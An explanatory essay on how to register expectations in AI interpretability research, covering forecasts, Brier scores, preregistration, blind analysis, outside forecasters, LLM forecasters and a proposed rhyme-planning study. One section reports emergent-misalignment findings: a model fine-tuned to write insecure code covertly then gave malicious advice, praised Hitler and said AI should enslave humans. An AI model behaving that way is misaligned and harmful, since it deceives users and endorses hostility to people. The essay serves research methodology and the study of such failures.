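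## How to record an expectation so that its failure counts

The rhyme study did not use a sample of poems chosen before the researchers looked inside the model, so it can't show how Haiku writes verse in general. The researchers also left no record of what they believed beforehand, which they would need to learn how wrong they had been about it. Other sciences have developed ways of getting both the sample and the record, and AI researchers have begun to use some of them.

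### A dated forecast

The easiest way to record an expectation is to write a dated note with probabilities. If a team member had written "improvisation 40%, planning 30%, something else 30%" before tracing the couplet, nobody would now have to guess that person's confidence from the wording of a blog post, and hindsight bias couldn't change the numbers.

A note like this can also be scored. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability $p$ that someone gave and what happened, $y$, which is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't:

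$$(p - y)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. Haiku didn't improvise the carrot couplet, so a researcher who had put the chance of improvisation at 40% would score 0.16, and one who had put it at 90% would score 0.81.

One score is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, because someone who is rightly 90% sure will still be wrong one time in ten. But Lindsey and colleagues traced many prompts, and a forecast for each would have helped show whether their method finds mechanisms that researchers wouldn't have guessed, a question they could only answer subjectively.

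A forecast doesn't settle what counts as planning, though, and it leaves researchers free to analyse the data however they like afterwards.

### Two kinds of preregistration

Preregistration can restrict that freedom, but people use the word for two different things. *The preregistration revolution needs to distinguish between predictions and analyses* distinguishes between registering a prediction, which clarifies where a hypothesis came from, and registering an analysis plan, which clarifies how researchers produced the evidence. An analysis plan needs far more detail. In the Psychonomic Society's *Prediction, pre-specification and transparency*, a researcher who usually has only a mild hunch considers it appropriate to register a vague claim, whereas in an analysis plan meant to control false alarms, "the details are everything".

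The team could have registered its prediction about the couplet in one sentence. An analysis plan would have had to list the poems, the layers, the steering strength and the result that would count as planning. The team could hardly have written that plan before seeing its first few graphs.

AI researchers sometimes fix part of a study in advance. In 2025, Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues reported emergent misalignment. After they trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user, it also gave malicious advice and said that AI should enslave humans. Their published evaluation includes a file of 48 preregistered questions on subjects such as medical advice and vulnerable users. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) describes using the same file later, with 100 sampled answers to each question and a fixed cutoff for calling an answer misaligned.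 Fixing the questions stops researchers from keeping only those that produce shocking answers, but it doesn't show that the questions are typical of what users ask.

### Whether the exploratory label matters

Preregistration is supposed to separate confirmatory research, which tests a hypothesis stated in advance, from exploratory research. Some psychologists think people make too much of this distinction. Szollosi and Donkin (2021), in *Arrested Theory Development*, blame psychology's replication problems on too many flexible theories. A good theory, they argue, is hard to vary, so it can't easily be adjusted to fit whatever result comes up. If "planning" can mean storing a word, a sound or a topic, registering a prediction that the model plans adds little.

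In *Exploratory hypothesis tests can be more compelling than confirmatory hypothesis tests*, Rubin and Donkin (2022) accept that a result can't support a hypothesis if researchers have already used it to justify that hypothesis. But they argue that readers can check for this circularity by reading the justification, without knowing when it was written. One result may suggest a hypothesis, and a second, independent result may then test it, even within the same unplanned analysis. They also think exploratory tests can avoid some biases, including those that come from commitment to a prediction. They claim only that some exploratory tests are more convincing than some confirmatory ones.

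A reader of the rhyme study can see that the steering results played no part in forming the planning hypothesis, and registering the expectation in advance would not have made this any clearer.

The psychologist Daniël Lakens defends preregistration on other grounds. Rubin quotes him as saying that its goal is to let others "transparently evaluate the capacity of a test to falsify a prediction". Mayo takes a similar view in *Preregistration has a socio-epistemological and a logical rationale* (2026). She writes that a severe testing account was never meant to be just a definition, and that people also need practical ways to audit whether a test was severe.

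This reply succeeds against Rubin and Donkin where the published justification is incomplete. Readers of the rhyme study can check its reasoning for circularity, but they can't tell how many steering strengths the team tried or how it chose the poems it searched for planned words. Those choices affect the false-alarm rate, and a registered plan would have revealed them. Szollosi and Donkin's point still holds, however, because registering a plan with a vague criterion doesn't make the criterion more precise.

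### Hiding the answer

Physicists use blind analysis when analysts can't help knowing what result they want. Roodman, in *Blind Analysis in Particle Physics*, defines it as a measurement made without looking at the answer. In an early example, published in 1933, Frank Dunnington measured the ratio of the electron's charge to its mass. Calculating the ratio required knowing an angle in the apparatus. Dunnington asked a machinist to choose an angle around 340° and didn't measure it accurately until he had finished the analysis.

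Particle physicists now do this in software. For a rare event, they may hide the region of the data where it would appear until they have fixed their methods. For a precise measurement, a program can add a secret constant $C$ and randomly flip the sign:

$$\text{hidden value} = \pm 1 \times \text{true value} + C$$

The analysts can then look for errors without knowing whether a correction moves the result towards the expected answer. *Hyper Suprime-Cam Year 3 Results* (2023) describes an analysis that used several altered catalogues of galaxies. The team agreed beforehand which checks the analysis had to pass before they removed the alterations, and they didn't change the main results afterwards.

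Blinding mainly guards against researchers searching harder for errors when a result is unexpected. Feynman noticed this habit in measurements after Millikan's, and *Introduction to Statistical Issues in Particle Physics* describes it in more recent experiments. Roodman cites a set of published measurements of particle lifetimes that agree suspiciously well, with a closeness that would occur by chance only 1.5% of the time.

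Golub (2023), in *Blind analysis in Physics experiments*, thinks that there is little evidence of bias in physics and that blinding, the proposed remedy, has serious drawbacks. It can hide errors that come to light only during the analysis, as well as unexpected events. Golub cites the physicist Burton Richter, who searched for a rare particle decay while assuming, from an earlier experiment, that it happened less than once in a million times. After hearing that another laboratory had seen it about once in ten thousand times, Richter changed the search and found the signal, which had been visible from the first day. MacCoun and Perlmutter (2015), who want other fields to adopt blind analysis, argue instead that it exposes researchers to unexpected patterns.

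Golub also quotes two advocates of blinding who concede that perhaps no blind technique works when people identify signals by inspecting events one at a time. Researchers read attribution graphs this way. Lindsey and colleagues labelled their features before measuring what steering did, which is partial blinding, but whoever labelled the "rabbit" feature could have known that the line ended in "rabbit".

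### Forecasts from people who don't know the result

A team's own forecasts can't show whether the result would have surprised anyone else. *Predict science to improve science* (DellaVigna, Pope and Vivalt, 2019) proposes collecting outsiders' predictions before a study's results are known. If people later say they knew the result all along, their claim can be checked against those predictions. The predictions can also make a null result publishable, because finding no effect is informative if experts expected a large one. Over time, they show whose forecasts to trust when choosing what to test.

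The Social Science Prediction Platform now lists 150 studies and more than 76,000 predictions. In a pilot for it, DellaVigna, Otis and Vivalt (2020), in *Forecasting the Results of Experiments*, collected 772 predictions from 106 people and concluded that 15 to 30 forecasters should be enough for similar projects. But the range of the answer slider affected the predictions. People whose slider ran from −0.5 to 0.5 standard deviations predicted an average effect of 0.12, while those whose slider ran from −1 to 1 predicted 0.21.

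Outsiders' forecasts show what people expected, which isn't always what they had good reason to expect. DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025), in *Forecasting Social Science*, analysed 100 projects and found that forecasters overestimated effects on average, although the average forecast still predicted well which effects would be larger. More confident forecasters were less accurate.

The emergent misalignment researchers surveyed other researchers before publishing. *On Emergent Misalignment* quotes Evans as saying that they showed people who didn't know the results a long list of possible findings, which mixed the real ones with plausible alternatives, and asked how surprising each would be. The respondents found the real results highly surprising, especially the praise of Hitler and the hostility to humans. When someone online suggested that the finding was unsurprising, Evans could point to the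 survey.

Mixing real findings with invented ones was a good design, because respondents couldn't tell which answer would flatter the authors. But ratings of surprise are not probabilities, and the authors wrote the list after they knew the results, so dull alternatives could have made the real findings stand out. The survey also didn't make the discovery itself a test. In *Finding Emergent Misalignment*, Betley describes it as luck. The team was studying whether models can describe their own habits, and Betley happened to ask one how aligned it was with human values. A later question drew a clearly misaligned answer, though the final version of that question does so only about 5% of the time. Someone who asked it ten times would have a 40% chance of seeing even one:

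$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 0.40$$

Nobody could have registered a prediction of that discovery in advance, but the survey still produced evidence of what people expected, which the rhyme study lacks. The Anthropic team could have run a similar survey in an afternoon, after tracing the couplet and before announcing the result.

### Forecasts from language models

Language models can forecast the results of AI experiments too, and researchers have started to measure how well. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, took pairs of competing ideas from conference papers and asked models which idea in each pair had performed better. A version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on 6,000 older pairs and able to search earlier papers was right on 77% of 1,585 newer pairs. Models without this training did no better than guessing.

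On 45 pairs about language processing, the system got 29 right (64.4%) and the majority vote of five human experts got 22 right (48.9%). With so few pairs, the 95% intervals run from about 50% to 77% for the system and 35% to 63% for the experts, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Still, the experts did no better than chance, which is a reason to be wary of anyone who calls an AI result obvious.

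Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, studied a problem close to emergent misalignment. Their benchmark has over 5,000 questions about whether training a given model on a given dataset will make a particular kind of misbehaviour significantly more common. They measured how often a forecaster ranks a case where misbehaviour increased above one where it didn't; guessing would score 0.5. Leading models that only read the question scored between 0.48 and 0.65. A system that combined a model's reading of the dataset with three other signals, such as how often that kind of misbehaviour had emerged before, reached 0.80. Its Brier score, for which lower is better, was 0.134. Always answering 22%, roughly the share of test cases where misbehaviour emerged, would have scored about 0.17, so the system's forecasts were useful but far from certain.

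Experience with similar experiments seems to improve predictions. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026), which draws on over 2,600 experimental records, giving models knowledge from earlier experiments in the same setting raised the rank correlation between predicted and actual outcomes by 0.27. In a related test in *TasteVal* (2026), models predict the scores of 1,173 experiments after seeing earlier results from the same run.

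Models have an advantage over people in forecasting old results because their training data stops at a fixed date. A model whose training data ended in 2024 can't have read about the rhyme study, so researchers could still ask it how Haiku would complete the couplet and get an answer free of hindsight, provided that the question didn't give the result away. But a model that performs near chance on such questions would give only weak evidence of what a well-informed person should have expected.

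### Working with people who expect the opposite

*How scientists fool themselves*, a feature in *Nature*, lists collaboration with academic rivals among the ways to reduce bias. In an adversarial collaboration, people who expect opposite results design a study together and agree beforehand on what each result would mean. Each side has a motive to find flaws the other would overlook.

A less formal case shows the benefit. In *Many hands make tight work*, Silberzahn and Uhlmann (2015) recall publishing evidence that Germans with noble-sounding surnames were more likely to become managers. Uri Simonsohn, a sceptic, asked for the data and found no connection using a better method. The three then wrote a joint commentary. Silberzahn and Uhlmann later gave 29 teams the same data about football referees and asked them all whether players with darker skin get more red cards. Twenty teams found a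 statistically significant effect and nine didn't, and after discussion the teams still didn't agree on a single best method.

Rivals who work together can expose choices that a single team would unintentionally hide, but they may still disagree at the end. For the rhyme question, people who had long assumed that models plan could have worked with people who expected improvisation, though they would first have had to agree on what a plan is.

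### A study of rhyme that either side could lose

Suppose the two camps want to know how often a model plans its rhymes. They choose an open model that neither has examined. Someone outside the team draws opening lines at random from a large new collection, so that the model can't reproduce famous couplets such as the one about the carrot. The larger models that Hanna and Ameisen studied rhymed about 60% of the time, so 350 opening lines should yield about 210 rhymed couplets. The team keeps the first 200.

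The team practises on 30 further lines to choose the layers and the steering strength, then writes down these choices and discards the lines. *Reproducibility and Replication of Experimental Particle Physics Results* (2020) sets the same rule for physicists, who must leave early data out of the final result if they used it to design a fully blind analysis.

The written criterion is adapted from Nainani and colleagues. A planned word is present at the newline if a feature there represents one particular word, the model ends the line with that word, and suppressing the feature both removes the word and changes at least one word before it.

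Three comparisons show how far to trust the criterion:

- **An early token.** The team applies the criterion to the second word of each opening line. The model hasn't yet read the word it must rhyme with, so nearly every detection here is a false alarm.
- **Text that doesn't rhyme.** The model continues the same 200 opening lines in prose. Detections here may be false alarms or real plans for the end of a sentence, so they show whether the effect is specific to rhyme.
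- **A known target.** In 100 more prompts, the team tells the model which word to end on. The model has the word before it starts, so these prompts give a rough estimate of how many plans the method can detect. The estimate may be too high, because a word in the prompt is probably easier to find than one the model thought of itself.

The readers who label features see only the passages on which each feature is active. They don't know whether the feature came from a couplet, prose, an early token or a known target, and they don't see how the line ended. They write down the word they think the feature stands for, and a program compares that word with the ending. This avoids the difficulty with human inspection, because readers can examine each case closely without learning the answer. At ten minutes each, the 700 cases would take one reader about 117 hours.

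Let $d$ be the share of couplets in which the team detects a planned word, $f$ the false-alarm rate and $s$ the share of real plans that the method detects. The share of lines that the model planned is then approximately

$$\frac{d - f}{s - f}$$

This rearranges the earlier calculation for Haiku, but the comparisons now supply estimates of the error rates that had to be assumed there.

The number of couplets determines how small a share the study can detect. The table assumes 5% false alarms, an equal number of early tokens for comparison, an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, and a 5% significance level. The figures for the smallest samples are rough.

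| Couplets | Detection rate needed | Planned share, if the method finds 80% of plans | Planned share, if it finds 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 34% | 39% | 65% |
| 50 | 24% | 25% | 42% |
| 100 | 17% | 16% | 27% |
| 200 | 13% | 11% | 18% |
| 400 | 10% | 7% | 12% |

With 25 couplets, the study could easily miss a model that plans a quarter of its rhymes. With 200, it would probably detect one that plans only a ninth of them. Using 400 would double the work for a modest gain in sensitivity.

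Testing more couplets is better than sampling the same couplet many times. Ma and Rui drew 20 samples from each of their five pairs of prompts. Gemma-3-27B switched rhymes 63% of the time, but the rate varied from 40% to 90% between pairs, so they treated the pair as the unit of analysis and got a 95% interval of 48% to 78%. One hundred independent samples would have given about 54% to 72%, so their estimate was only as precise as one from about 40 independent samples.

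Before the study starts, both sides sign a statement of what each result will mean. They will conclude that the model improvises only if the method finds at least 70 of the 100 known targets and the 95% interval for the planned share lies entirely below 10%. They will conclude that it plans if the interval lies entirely above 50%. Anything in between will mean that the model does some of each or that the study is inconclusive.

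If the test used 200 couplets and a method that finds 80% of plans, a model that never plans would meet the standard for improvisation about nine times in ten, while a model that plans a tenth of its lines would meet it less than one time in twenty. The hypothesis that the model improvises could then pass a severe test, which it couldn't do in the original study.

Each camp also records probabilities for the planned share. Suppose the improvisation camp gives 70% to a share below 10%, 20% to the middle range and 10% to a share above 50%, while the planning camp gives 10%, 30% and 60%. A share above 50% would then favour the planning camp by 6 to 1, and a share below 10% would favour the improvisation camp by 7 to 1. Thirty outside researchers also make this forecast, on a scale from 0% to 100% so that a narrower range doesn't influence their answers.

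Researchers who expect planning might object that the model could store its plan on the last word of the opening line instead of the newline. The team can agree to test both positions, but it would also need to test two early tokens, because checking a second position increases the chance of a false alarm.

The model may do something that neither camp has thought of. The team therefore sets aside another 200 opening lines that nobody examines during the main study. If the readers notice something odd, such as features for a whole family of rhymes, the team can write a new criterion and test it on these lines, which played no part in suggesting it.
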